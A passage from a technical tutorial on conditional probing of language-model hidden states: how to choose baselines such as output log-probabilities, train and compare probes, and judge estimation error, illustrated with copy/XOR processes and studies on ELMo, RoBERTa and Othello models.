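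Targets also differ in how predictable they are, which makes their bit counts hard to compare. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes dividing a gain by the *headroom*, the difference between how well the target can be predicted from the baseline and from the full input. In one experiment, transformers learned to combine the results of simulated studies. When the data changed, the gain in *R*² from adding the hidden state to the baseline fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, and the probe still recovered a 0.95 share of it, so the smaller gain did not mean that the representation had degraded. For sampled continuations, the headroom in bits is H_V(Y | *p*) − H(Y | prefix), where the second term comes from the two-step forecast.

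### Baselines from weak to strong

The weakest baseline is the frequency of each token, and an ordinary probe only has to beat that. A stronger baseline is a table of how often each token appears *k* places after the current one. Extending the table to the last *n* tokens gives an *n*-gram baseline. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes predictors of this kind because a language model might do well from recent tokens without tracking any deeper structure.

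A baseline computed from the text can overturn a claim about what hidden states contain. Garg applied such a baseline to four influential probing studies, which had reported finding geographical knowledge, Othello positions, the truth of statements and users' demographic traits in language models' hidden states. Some of the claims held up, but the text alone largely explained the results behind others.

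A list of the K largest next-token probabilities is a partial version of *p*. It is a suitable baseline for asking what an outsider could already infer, since many services expose only such a list. Morris and Zhao (2023) distinguish this kind of access from full probabilities, probabilities on request and sampled text in *Language Model Inversion*. They note that with enough queries, an outsider can reconstruct the probabilities even from sampled text. The limit on queries is therefore part of the baseline.

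If the list of logits is sorted by size, a probe given only the numbers can't identify which token each one belongs to. The first number may belong to "San" at one position and to "the" at another. Fedzechkina and colleagues instead used a fixed set of tokens, those whose logits reached the highest values anywhere in the training data. To imitate a service that returns only the top 20 logits, they replaced each logit outside the top 20 with the smallest one in it.

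The full distribution is the strongest summary of the model's next-token prediction, and it can be compressed. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir and Morris, 2025) does this without loss, using a linear map. For GPT-J-6B, about 4,096 numbers can represent all 50,400 probabilities.

Garg recommends choosing the baseline to suit the research question, without regard to the probe scores. When no single baseline is right, a nested series of baselines is more informative. A researcher might start with the current token, then add the log-probabilities, then the realised next token, and report what the hidden state adds at each stage.

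### Probabilities and log-probabilities

An ideal predictor can take logarithms itself, so it does equally well with either form of *p*. An affine probe cannot.

Suppose *p* gives "New" a probability of *r* and "Los" a probability of 1 − *r*, and that "York" always follows "New" and "Angeles" always follows "Los". The correct probability of "York" is then *r*. For softmax to return it, the score for "York" must exceed the score for "Angeles" by ln(*r*/(1 − *r*)). A probe on the log-probabilities can do this exactly by using ln *r* and ln(1 − *r*) as its scores. With a probe on the probabilities, the difference between the scores is linear in *r*, but it would have to be 0 at *r* = 0.5, 2.20 at 0.9 and 4.60 at 0.99. No line fits these points, because the slope is 5.5 between the first two and 27 between the last two. Adding the hidden state as an input can then correct the probe's errors,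 and the improvement could be mistaken for information that *p* lacks.

The gap is wider for rare tokens. If a word's probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.0001, the probability changes by 0.00009 and its natural logarithm by 2.3. Shifting a probe's score by 2.3 then takes a weight of about 25,600 on the probability but only 1 on the log-probability. These small probabilities may well contain information about the topic.

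This affects even the last layer. Adding the normalised final state to the log-probabilities gives an affine probe no new information, but adding it to the raw probabilities can help the probe a good deal, purely because softmax is nonlinear.

Log-probabilities are the better default, but they have a blind spot of their own. "Angeles" can follow "Port" as well as "Los", so its probability two places ahead is a sum over possible next tokens:

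P(y) = Σ *p*(*x*) P(y | *x*)

An affine function of log-probabilities cannot compute that sum in general. A researcher can handle this case by adding this predictor to the family, with a learned table in place of P(y | *x*).

### What the output distribution leaves uncontrolled

After the word "between", the token two places ahead is often "and", as in "between Paris and Rome". A table of counts can capture this pattern without a language model. The output distribution after "between" covers many names, numbers and pronouns, so an affine probe may struggle to infer from it that the current word was "between". A probe on the hidden state can probably read the current word easily, and would then beat the baseline by using this common English pattern.

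Topic has a similar effect. In an article about football, "goal" is more likely than usual at every later position. But after "Manchester", nearly all the next-token probability may go to "United" and "City", so the remaining information about the topic appears only in tiny probabilities. A hidden state that encodes the topic therefore improves predictions of later tokens, even if it doesn't anticipate any particular word.

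The log-probabilities determine these facts in principle, but a restricted probe may be unable to extract them, so the baseline can include them directly. A one-hot vector can represent the current token, and word counts from the preceding hundred tokens can represent the topic. When Hewitt and colleagues probed RoBERTa for parts of speech, they showed that such a control can change the conclusion. Subtracting the probe's score on the word's own embedding from its score on the hidden state suggested that the information faded in deeper layers. When they instead gave the probe the embedding and the hidden state together, they found that the information missing from the embedding persisted in those layers.

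### The copy and XOR processes

Two artificial processes allow an exact calculation. Both emit bits in blocks of three, *a*, *b* and *c*, where *a* and *b* are independent fair coin flips. In the copy process *c* repeats *a*, and in the XOR process *c* is *a* XOR *b*. The observer and the baseline predictor are both given the *phase*, which is the current position in the block. The target Y is the bit two places ahead.

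A *belief state* is an ideal observer's set of probabilities over the internal states of the process. Either process needs five such states. One marks the start of a block, two record the value of *a* after the first bit, and two record the coming value of *c* after the second. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, who trained a transformer on the XOR process, give the rule for updating a belief. Write the belief as a row vector η, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the matrix whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that the process emits *x* and moves from state *i* to state *j*. After the observer reads *x*, the new belief is

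η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones. At the start of a block, an observer who knows the phase puts probability 1 on the start state. If the next bit is 1, the product ηT⁽¹⁾ has a single nonzero entry of 1/2, for the state that records *a* = 1. Dividing by the sum of the entries, also 1/2, turns it back into 1. The observer therefore always knows the exact internal state.

The output distribution retains less information. Balcells and colleagues note that a matrix converts any belief into next-token probabilities, but that this conversion generally can't be inverted. Here the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in the start state and in both states after *a*, so three beliefs share one output distribution, and Shannon's quantity can be positive.

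The token two ahead depends on which bit the observer has just read:

- After *c*, the next two bits are the *a* and *b* of a new block. Y is the new *b*, an unflipped coin, so the loss is 1 bit with or without the belief state.
- After *a*, the next bit is *b* and Y is *c*. The output distribution gives even odds whatever *a* was, so the loss from *p* is 1 bit in both processes. In the copy process the belief state contains *a*, which equals *c*, and the loss falls to 0. In the XOR process *c* also depends on *b*, which has not yet appeared. Both values of *c* remain equally likely, and the loss stays at 1 bit.
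- After *b*, the output distribution puts all its probability on the correct *c*. But Y is the *a* of the next block, another unflipped coin, so the loss is 1 bit with or without the belief state.

Each case occurs a third of the time. In both processes, then,

H(Y | *p*) = (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1 bit

Adding the belief state gives

Copy: H(Y | *p*, η) = (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3 bit, so η adds 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 bit

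XOR: H(Y | *p*, η) = (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1 bit, so η adds 1 − 1 = 0 bits

If both predictors also receive the realised next token X, nothing changes after *c* or *b*, because Y is still a coin flip independent of X. After *a*, X is *b* and Y is *c*. A predictor with only *p* and *b* still lacks *a*, so its loss remains 1 bit in both processes, and H(Y | *p*, X) is again 1 bit. The belief state supplies *a*. In the copy process *a* equals *c*, so the loss is 0, as before. In the XOR process *a* and *b* together determine *c*, so the loss falls to 0 there too. The average loss with the belief state is therefore (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3 bit in each process, and the belief state adds 1/3 bit in each.

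| Last bit read | Copy: loss with *p* and η | XOR: loss with *p* and η | Copy: loss with *p*, X and η | XOR: loss with *p*, X and η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *a* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *b* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Loss without η | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| What η adds | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

A larger baseline can thus raise the measured value. The chain rule for mutual information explains why. If the next token is independent of the hidden state once *p* is known, then

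I(Y; *h* | *p*, X) = I(Y; *h* | *p*) + I(X; *h* | *p*, Y)

The last term cannot be negative, so conditioning on the realised next token never lowers the Shannon value when this condition holds. It holds for the ideal observer here, with the belief state in place of *h*, and for tokens sampled directly from a model's own *p*. In the XOR process, the last term accounts for the whole 1/3 bit, because anyone who knows *c* can work out *b* from *a*.

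So a zero for the XOR process without X does not show that the belief state holds nothing useful for later, because the state holds half of the information needed at the next position. But affine probes that receive η and X as separate inputs would still give zero, because they cannot compute an XOR. Giving the probe a separate weight matrix for each value of X solves this, because the answer is *a* when *b* is fixed at 0 and the opposite of *a* when *b* is fixed at 1.

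The useful information in both processes is *a*, which is the current token at the moment when it matters. Once the baseline includes the current token, an ideal predictor that knows the phase gains nothing more from the belief state, with or without X. The belief state does provide a third of a bit relative to *p*, but remembering one token is enough to get the same gain.

### When to supply the realised next token

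Measuring without X shows what someone could forecast at position *t*, while conditioning on X shows what information at *t* is still useful after the next token has appeared. The second measurement is closer to the model's own situation, since attention at *t* + 1 can combine the new token with hidden states from *t*. For larger *k*, a researcher can condition on all the tokens in between to test whether the old hidden state still helps predict Y.

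Conditioning on the realised next token, X, also guards against a weakness of using corpus text as the target. A model's hidden states can contain better information about the next token than its output distribution does. Balcells and colleagues prompted language models with sequences from artificial processes and fitted predictors of the next token to each layer. For most combinations of model and process, those predictors came closer to the true next-token probabilities than the model's own output did. A hidden state that improves the forecast of the next token will usually also improve the forecast of the token after it, and conditioning on X removes that indirect gain.

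| Research question | Target | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Can a probe recover anything about later text? | Corpus text | Token frequencies |
| Does the hidden state improve on ordinary word statistics? | Corpus text | Current token or last *n* tokens |
| Does it improve on the model's next-token prediction? | Corpus text | Full log-probabilities |
| Does it improve on that prediction and local statistics together? | Corpus text | Full log-probabilities, current token and topic |
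| Does it reveal what the model will write under greedy decoding? | Greedy continuation | Full log-probabilities, current token and topic |
| Does it reveal what the model is likely to write when it samples? | Sampled continuation or two-step forecast | Full log-probabilities, current token and topic |
| Does it reveal more than a service shows its users? | Continuation under the service's decoding method | Visible text and top-K log-probabilities |
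| Does it predict how the model will later distribute its probability? | Later output distribution | Full log-probabilities, current token, topic and the tokens in between |
| Does it hold information that becomes useful once the next token is known? | Corpus text or sampled continuation | Full log-probabilities, current token, topic and realised next token |

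## Training and comparing the two probes

Conditional V-information compares two best possible predictors, which nobody can observe. A researcher can instead train two probes from the family V, one on the baseline and one on the baseline plus the hidden state, and compute the difference between their losses on held-out text. Hewitt and colleagues introduced this method as *conditional probing*.

### The procedure

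For a distance *k* and a baseline consisting of the log-probabilities, written *p* for short, the steps are as follows.

1. Run the language model over a collection of documents. At each sampled position *t*, save *p*, the hidden state *h* from every layer under study, and the target token y at *t* + *k*.
2. Divide the documents into training, validation and test sets, keeping all the positions from one document in the same set.
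3. Train a baseline probe *f*₁ on [*p*; **0**], where **0** is a vector of zeros with the same length as *h*.
4. Train a combined probe *f*₂ of the same design on [*p*; *h*], using the same positions.
5. Give both probes the same number of attempts with different learning rates, weight penalties and training lengths, and keep the version of each with the lowest validation loss.
6. Compute the average difference over the N test positions: (1/N) Σ [log₂ *f*₂(*p*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ)(yᵢ) − log₂ *f*₁(*p*ᵢ)(yᵢ)].
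7. Repeat for each layer and each distance.

Step 6 gives the baseline probe's loss minus the combined probe's loss, in bits. Most software reports cross-entropy using natural logarithms, so dividing the difference by 0.693 converts it to bits. Both probes receive *p* and any other baseline inputs, such as the current token.

Splitting by document matters because positions in one document share names, topics and much of their preceding text. A probe trained on one half of an article about San Diego would have an unfair advantage on the other half. Fedzechkina and colleagues took the same precaution with images, keeping all questions about an image and its noisy copies in the same set.

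The zeros in step 3 are only a placeholder. According to Hewitt and colleagues, any constant works, as does a probe that takes only the baseline as input. *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?* (2024) also uses zero vectors as the empty input when it measures V-information layer by layer in LLaMA 2.

It is easy to tune the baseline probe less carefully than the combined probe, because the combined probe is the interesting one. But a badly chosen learning rate can raise a probe's cross-entropy by a tenth of a bit, and if this happens only to the baseline probe, the hidden state's measured contribution will be a tenth of a bit too high. The validation score should be cross-entropy rather than accuracy. In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) trained four language models to classify pairs of sentences and found that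 overfitting lowered the V-information well before it much reduced accuracy.

The baseline probe depends on the distance *k* but not on the layer, so it needs training only once for each *k*. For the 28 layers of GPT-J-6B and distances of 2, 3 and 4, there are 3 baseline probes and 84 combined probes.

### Four losses and three scores

Two further probes, one with no input and one with only the hidden state, allow a comparison with older methods. The numbers below are invented and describe a middle layer and the token two positions ahead.

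| Input to the probe | Loss on test documents |
|---|---|
| Nothing (token frequencies) | 9.0 bits |
| Output distribution | 6.2 bits |
| Hidden state | 6.0 bits |
| Output distribution and hidden state | 5.9 bits |

An ordinary future-token probe gives 9.0 − 6.0 = 3.0 bits. *Baselined probing* subtracts the baseline probe's score from the hidden-state probe's score, which gives 6.2 − 6.0 = 0.2 bits. Conditional probing gives 6.2 − 5.9 = 0.3 bits. The output distribution alone accounts for 2.8 bits, so most of the information the ordinary probe measured was available without looking inside the model.

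Baselined and conditional probing differ by 0.1 bits because the output distribution also contains something that the probe can't get from the hidden state. Adding *p* to a probe that already has *h* lowers its loss from 6.0 to 5.9. In general,

baselined score = I_V(*h* → Y | *p*) − I_V(*p* → Y | *h*)

or 0.2 = 0.3 − 0.1 in the example. Baselined probing measures a balance between what the hidden state adds to the output distribution and what the output distribution adds to the hidden state. A middle layer may well lack something of this kind, because the layers above it go on to fetch information from earlier positions and work out the next token. The baselined score counts that against the hidden state, although the question was only what the hidden state adds.

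With the best predictors in V, the baselined score is therefore never higher than the conditional score. It can be zero or negative even when the hidden state adds information. If the probe on the hidden state alone had a loss of 6.4 bits and the other losses stayed the same, the baselined score would be −0.2 bits, while the conditional score would still be 0.3 bits.

Garg computed both kinds of score for a model trained on Othello games, using accuracy instead of bits. Othello players capture discs by flipping them to their own colour. Garg's baseline recorded who had placed each disc but ignored the flips. Linear probes classified each square as black, white or empty with 76.8 per cent accuracy from the baseline, 74.5 per cent from the hidden state and 76.7 per cent from both. The baselined score of −2.3 points makes the hidden state look worse than a crude record of the moves, while the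 conditional score of −0.1 points shows that the hidden state added nothing to that record that a linear probe could use.

When the hidden state retains everything useful in the baseline, the two methods give about the same result. Garg relabelled the same squares as "mine", "theirs" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. Accuracy was then 80.8 per cent from the baseline alone, 98.6 per cent from the hidden state alone and 98.9 per cent from both together, so the gain is about 18 points by either method.

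### Parts of speech in ELMo and RoBERTa

Hewitt and colleagues tested conditional probing on grammar and meaning rather than on later tokens. They used ELMo and RoBERTa, two models that read text in both directions. The baseline was each model's word embedding, the vector for a word before the model uses its context. Affine probes predicted five properties: coarse parts of speech (17 tags such as noun and verb), finer-grained English parts of speech, a word's grammatical relation to the word it depends on, named entities, and whether a sentence was positive or negative.

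ELMo has two layers above the embeddings. For coarse parts of speech, baselined probing gave 0.20 bits for the lower layer and 0.16 for the upper one, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. The difference between the layers fell from 0.04 bits to 0.02, so about half of the apparent loss in the upper layer was information that the word embedding already supplied. For grammatical relations, baselined probing gave 0.99 and 0.81 bits, and conditional probing gave 1.00 and 0.87.

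The effect is clearer in RoBERTa, which has twelve layers above the embeddings. These values for coarse parts of speech follow from the losses that Hewitt and colleagues list for each layer:

| RoBERTa layer | Baselined score | Conditional score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.191 bits | 0.194 bits |
| 4 | 0.219 bits | 0.226 bits |
| 8 | 0.207 bits | 0.227 bits |
| 12 | 0.175 bits | 0.219 bits |

Between layers 4 and 12, the baselined score falls by a fifth, but the conditional score falls by only 3 per cent. The upper layers lose information about the word itself, which the embedding can supply, but keep nearly all the information from context. Conditioning also narrows the differences between layers for grammatical relations, but it does not change the trend for named entities or sentiment.

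Some of the sentiment results show that these estimates are noisy. In layer 4, a probe on the hidden state alone had a loss of 0.545 bits, and adding the word embedding raised it to 0.549. An extra input can't make the best affine predictor worse, so the rise must come from imperfect training or limited data, and gains of a few thousandths of a bit on that task mean little. All of these figures come from development sets, which researchers normally use for tuning, so a separate test set, as in step 2, is safer.

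For later tokens, the baseline is the model's output distribution, which deeper layers gradually approach, rather than a word embedding, which they gradually lose. Baselined probing therefore probably understates the early layers most, because they lack much of the information in the output distribution. Baselined scores could rise steadily through the network even if every layer held the same amount of information beyond the output distribution.

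### Fitting an output distribution into a probe

The probes in the part-of-speech study were small. RoBERTa's vectors contain 768 numbers, so an affine map from an embedding and a hidden state to 17 tags needs about 26,000 weights. An affine map from the 50,400 log-probabilities of GPT-J-6B to 50,400 possible future tokens needs 2.5 billion weights, more than a third as many as the language model has. The log-probabilities also take a lot of storage, about 200 gigabytes for a million positions at four bytes per number.

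A probe can take the normalised final hidden state *g* and the shared constant *c* as input instead of the log-probabilities. The log-probabilities are a linear function of *g* and *c*, and when the centred unembedding matrix has full column rank, *g* and *c* are also a linear function of the log-probabilities. For GPT-J-6B, a probe on these 4,097 numbers can make exactly the same predictions as one on all 50,400 log-probabilities. It needs about 206 million weights, and storing its inputs for a million positions takes 16 gigabytes.

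The extra number *c*, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, should be included because an affine probe can't compute it from *g*. Without it, a hidden state that tracks *c* would appear to contain information beyond the output distribution, even though the distribution already contains it. The stand-in also has to be the state after normalisation, because the length of the state before normalisation can't be recovered from the output distribution. A probe that needs the probabilities themselves, such as one that sums over possible next tokens, can recompute them from *g* with the model's own decoder.

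Other reductions lose information, and the effect on the measurement depends on which input is reduced. Principal component analysis, for example, keeps the directions in which the data vary most, which may not be the ones that help predict a later token. If a researcher compresses the output distribution this way, the hidden state may restore information that the compression removed, and this would be measured as added information. Compressing the hidden state is safer because an affine probe on a linear projection of *h* is also an affine probe on *h*, so the projection can only lower the conditional V-information. Garg did this with scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, reducing its hidden states to 64 components and leaving the baseline inputs uncompressed.

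The probe's output layer can also be made smaller. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* studies "a" and "an" using a design from *Future Lens*. The probe maps the hidden state at *t* to an estimate of the final state at *t* + 1, and the model's decoder turns that estimate into probabilities for the token at *t* + 2. For GPT-J-6B, an affine map from one 4,096-number vector to another needs only 17 million weights. This is a narrower family of predictors than affine maps to the whole vocabulary, because it can only produce distributions that the decoder can produce. A trainable constant for each token adds 50,400 parameters and lets the probe match the token frequencies. Both probes should have the same output layer.

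#### Scale

The scale of an affine probe's inputs doesn't change the V-entropy, because the probe can cancel any rescaling by changing its weights, but it does affect training. The log-probabilities of rare tokens may be around −15 while most of the numbers in a hidden state are close to zero, and one learning rate is unlikely to suit both. A penalty on large weights also restricts the use of inputs with small values more, since these need larger weights to have the same effect. The usual remedy is to subtract each input's average and divide by its standard deviation, using only the training documents to calculate both.

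Even then, a weight penalty can affect equivalent inputs differently. A probe can make the same predictions from the log-probabilities as from the pair *g* and *c*, but a prediction that needs only small weights on one may need large weights on the other. Step 5 should therefore include a range of penalties, with separate values for the baseline and the hidden state.

#### Starting from the baseline's predictions

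A combined probe with many inputs can end up worse than the baseline probe simply because it is harder to train. One way to prevent this is to train the baseline probe first, freeze its logits *s*(*p*), and let the hidden state correct them:

*f*₂(*p*, *h*) = softmax(*s*(*p*) + A*h* + *a*)

Here A is a matrix, *a* is a constant vector, and both start at zero. The combined probe therefore starts with exactly the baseline's predictions, and any improvement must come from A and *a*. If the baseline probe has converged, *a* should contribute nothing. This approach also takes little compute, because it reuses the same frozen logits for every layer.

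Freezing the baseline weights can understate the gain from the hidden state. Suppose the baseline contains a noisy version of some quantity and the hidden state contains the exact one. An unrestricted probe would ignore the baseline and use the hidden state, but with frozen logits the noise remains in every prediction. The frozen version is a special case of the full affine probe, so when both probes are optimal its gain is equal or smaller, which makes it a conservative estimate. A researcher who wants the full value can then unfreeze the baseline weights and continue training from the frozen solution.

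### Affine probes and larger ones

Garg's two labellings of the Othello board show how much the result can depend on the form of the probe. Both used the same kind of hidden state, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate "mine" into "black" or "white". But that translation is an XOR, which an affine probe can't compute, so the linear probes gained 18 points with the "mine" labels and nothing with the "black" and "white" labels. When Garg allowed nonlinear predictors, a probe on the hidden state reached 89 per cent on black, white and empty, compared with 80 per cent for the best predictor from the baseline.

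Hewitt and colleagues regard the choice of probe family as a hypothesis about how a model stores information. They cite researchers who favour simple probes, others who favour complex ones, and others who recommend reporting results for a range of sizes. For later tokens, testing a range of sizes is most useful for the baseline probe, which takes the output distribution as input. The probe on the hidden state can remain an affine map while the baseline network is enlarged until its validation loss stops falling.

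In the invented example, suppose a network with one hidden layer lowers the loss from 6.2 to 6.0 bits with the output distribution alone, and from 5.9 to 5.85 bits with both inputs. Adding the hidden state now reduces the loss by 0.15 bits instead of 0.3, so half of the original gain came from the affine probe's difficulty in using the output distribution. If the researcher then gives the hidden state a nonlinear network as well and the combined loss drops to 5.7 bits, the gain returns to 0.3, but it now includes information that a linear map can't extract. These three gains measure different things, and reporting only the largest would be misleading.

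Larger probes also need more data and more careful tuning. A network whose validation loss is still falling when training ends is not yet a fair baseline.

### Scores for single positions

An average gain of 0.3 bits could mean a small improvement everywhere or a large one at a few positions. The individual terms in step 6 can help to tell these apart. Ethayarajh and colleagues call such a term *pointwise V-information* (PVI) in the case without a baseline. With one, it becomes

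PVI(*h* → y | *p*) = log₂ *f*₂(*p*, *h*)(y) − log₂ *f*₁(*p*)(y)

Suppose the baseline probe gives "Diego" and "Francisco" a probability of 0.5 each, and the combined probe gives "Diego" 0.9 and "Francisco" 0.1. If the text continues with "Diego", the score is log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits. If it continues with "Francisco", the score is log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.32 bits. If "Diego" follows at 90% of such positions and "Francisco" at the other 10%, the average score is 0.53 bits.

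A negative score at one position is therefore normal and does not mean that the hidden state contains no information there. Ethayarajh and colleagues examined the lowest-scoring sentences in a collection labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, and found that some were mislabelled. In ordinary text, a misprint or an odd word choice could also lower the score.

Scores for individual examples vary in reliability. On a large dataset of sentence pairs, Ethayarajh and colleagues found correlations above 0.80 between different models' scores for the same examples. On the grammar dataset, where BERT could use less information, the correlations were between 0.40 and 0.65. Gains for later tokens are likely to be small compared with the total uncertainty about those tokens, so scores for single positions may well be unstable too, and averages over groups of positions are a better guide.

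Such an average is not the conditional V-information of the group, because both probes were trained to minimise loss over the whole collection, and a probe trained only on code, for example, might do better on code. The average still shows where the overall gain comes from, as long as the grouping uses something available at position *t*, such as the current token, the kind of document or the entropy of the output distribution. Grouping by the future token is misleading because it selects positions by their outcome. For example, among the positions where the combined probe favours "Diego", selecting only those that did continue with "Diego" would keep every gain of 0.85 bits and discard every loss of 2.32 bits.

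### Counting the cost of learning the probe

Conditional V-information depends only on the best predictor in V, not on how much data it takes to find that predictor. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a score that depends on both. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the hidden states, but only the sender has the labels. The score is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels. A good probe shortens the message, but the receiver doesn't have the probe, so the message length must also account for the probe in some way.

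In the *online code*, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block takes log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels, because there is no trained probe yet. The sender and receiver then train the same probe on that block and use it to code the next one. After each block, they retrain the probe on everything sent so far. Voita and Titov began with 0.1 per cent of the data and roughly doubled the amount at each step. A probe that learns quickly saves bits early, so the total reflects the whole learning curve and not only the probe's final performance.

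The *variational code* pays for the probe's weights directly. It replaces each fixed weight with a probability distribution, and its length is

KL(β ‖ α) + E[−Σ log₂ *f*_θ(xᵢ)(yᵢ)]

where β is the distribution over the weights θ, α is a distribution that both sides agreed on in advance, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence in bits, and the average E is over weights drawn from β. Weights that need little precision cost little to send.

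Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo with real parts of speech and with a control task, which gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can only memorise such tags. On the word embeddings, the probe was more accurate for the random tags (96.3 per cent) than for the real ones (93.7 per cent), but the online code was longer for the random tags (302 kilobits) than for the real ones (173 kilobits). Across ten probe designs on the embeddings, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

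The two codes gave similar results in these experiments. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Blier and Ollivier that variational codes were often much longer than online ones. Voita and Titov suggest that the choice of variational method may explain the different results. The online code is easier to add to conditional probing because it uses ordinary probes and only changes the training schedule.

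Hewitt and colleagues note that conditional probing also works with description length. The researcher computes one code length from the baseline and another from the baseline and hidden state together, then subtracts. The result can differ a good deal from the conditional V-information. In another invented example, a researcher has 8 million positions and sends the first million at the same cost in both cases:

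| Training positions | Positions encoded next | Loss from baseline | Loss from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 million | 6.5 bits | 6.8 bits |
| 2 million | 2 million | 6.3 bits | 6.4 bits |
| 4 million | 4 million | 6.2 bits | 6.1 bits |

After the first million positions, the message takes 43.9 million bits with the baseline alone and 44.0 million with both inputs, so by this measure adding the hidden state slightly hurts. But if probes trained on all 8 million positions reach the earlier losses of 6.2 and 5.9 bits, conditional probing still gives a gain of 0.3 bits. The combined probe has more weights to learn, and on this amount of data, the bits it saves don't make up for the extra bits it uses while learning.

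The relevant measure of what the hidden state adds is the 0.3-bit difference in loss, because the definition of V-information sets no limit on the training data. The code lengths measure how easily a probe can learn to use the addition, and the difference between them changes with the size of the dataset. With another 8 million positions at losses of 6.2 bits without the hidden state and 5.9 bits with it, the hidden state would save 2.4 million bits, enough to make its total code length the shorter of the two.

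## How the estimates go wrong and how to check them

A trained probe is rarely the best predictor in V, so its held-out loss estimates an upper bound on the V-entropy. Conditional probing subtracts one such loss from another, and the difference between two upper bounds is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true difference. McAllester and Stratos (2018) make this point about a similar estimate in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*.

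Let *e*₁ be the excess loss of the baseline probe, meaning the gap between its expected loss and the V-entropy, and let *e*₂ be the excess loss of the combined probe. Then

measured gain = I_V(*h* → Y | *p*) + *e*₁ − *e*₂ + sampling error

where the sampling error comes from the finite test set. An undertrained baseline probe has a large *e*₁ and inflates the gain. An overfitted combined probe has a large *e*₂ and deflates it.

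In the invented example with losses of 6.2 and 5.9 bits, suppose the best probes in V would reach 6.1 and 5.85. The true gain is then 0.25 bits, but the measured gain is 0.3. If the combined probe overfits and its loss rises to 6.25 bits, the measured gain falls to −0.05 while the true gain stays at 0.25.

McAllester and Stratos obtained negative values of this kind. They estimated the mutual information between related news articles by comparing a model that predicted an article on its own with one that also received the related article. The estimate was 120 bits per pair. When they shuffled the pairs, which made the true value close to zero, the estimate was −2.38 bits. For sentences paired with their translations, the estimate was 55 bits before shuffling and −2.64 bits after.

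### Excess loss in one of the probes

A researcher can create a large *e*₁ without noticing, for example by tuning the weight penalty for the combined probe and reusing it for the baseline probe. A shared penalty can also have the opposite effect by raising *e*₂, because a penalty strong enough to control thousands of weights on the hidden state may prevent the combined probe from using a weak signal.

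Even with careful tuning, each extra input adds some estimation error. For a probe trained without a penalty, a standard approximation of the excess loss, in nats, is the number of weights divided by twice the number of training examples (1 nat is 1.44 bits). It assumes that the examples are independent and far outnumber the weights, and that V contains the true distribution. If a probe only has to choose between "Diego" and "Francisco", adding a hidden state of 4,096 numbers adds 4,096 weights, so with 100,000 training positions the excess loss rises by about 0.02 nats, or 0.03 bits. An affine map from one 4,096-number vector to another has 4,096 times as many weights, so keeping its excess loss at 0.03 bits would take about 410 million positions.

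Weight penalties reduce this problem, and so does limiting the rank of the matrix that multiplies the hidden state. A rank-10 map between two 4,096-number vectors has about 82,000 weights instead of 17 million. The limit can have little effect on accuracy. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) found that a linear probe for parts of speech in ELMo was 97.2 per cent accurate without a rank limit and 97.0 per cent at rank 10. But predicting one of 50,400 tokens may well need a higher rank than predicting one of 45 tags.

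A small pilot can help decide how much data to collect. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposes using the pilot to measure the difference in loss between two probes, then choosing a training set large enough that a theoretical bound puts each probe's loss within half that difference of its optimum. If both losses are that close, their order cannot reverse. If the pilot finds almost no difference, there may be none, and Zhu and colleagues suggest repeating the pilot on other samples before collecting more data.

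### An incomplete baseline

More data does not help if the baseline is missing part of what it is supposed to control for. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. In a simulation of 120 days, the two had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33. In 92 per cent of 10,000 repeated simulations, ice cream sales still appeared to predict deaths after controlling for the heat ratings.

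The ratings had a *reliability* of 0.4, meaning that 40 per cent of their variance came from the actual temperature. Suppose that temperature has a correlation of ρ with both sales and deaths, which are otherwise unrelated, and write α for the reliability of the ratings. The correlation that remains after controlling for the ratings is then

ρ²(1 − α) / (1 − αρ²)

With ρ = 0.7 and α = 0.4, this is 0.37. If all the variables are Gaussian, that corresponds to 0.10 bits of conditional mutual information between sales and deaths given the ratings. Raising the reliability α to 0.8 reduces the mutual information to 0.02 bits, and it reaches zero only when the reliability is 1.

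These are population values, so a larger sample only makes a researcher more certain of them. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's cases, the confound had correlations of just 0.2 with the predictor and the outcome. With 30,000 observations and a reliability of 0.4, false positives still occurred 76 per cent of the time, compared with the nominal rate of 5 per cent.

Using only the top 20 next-token probabilities as the baseline can inflate the estimate of what a hidden state adds. The remaining 50,380 probabilities also help to predict later tokens, and the hidden state can supply some of the information they contain. The gain over the top 20 is real, but it does not show that the hidden state adds anything to the full output distribution. Repeating the measurement with more probabilities shows how much the omission matters. If the gain is 0.30 bits with the top 20 probabilities, 0.12 with the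 top 1,000 and 0.05 with all of them, most of the original gain came from information in the omitted probabilities.

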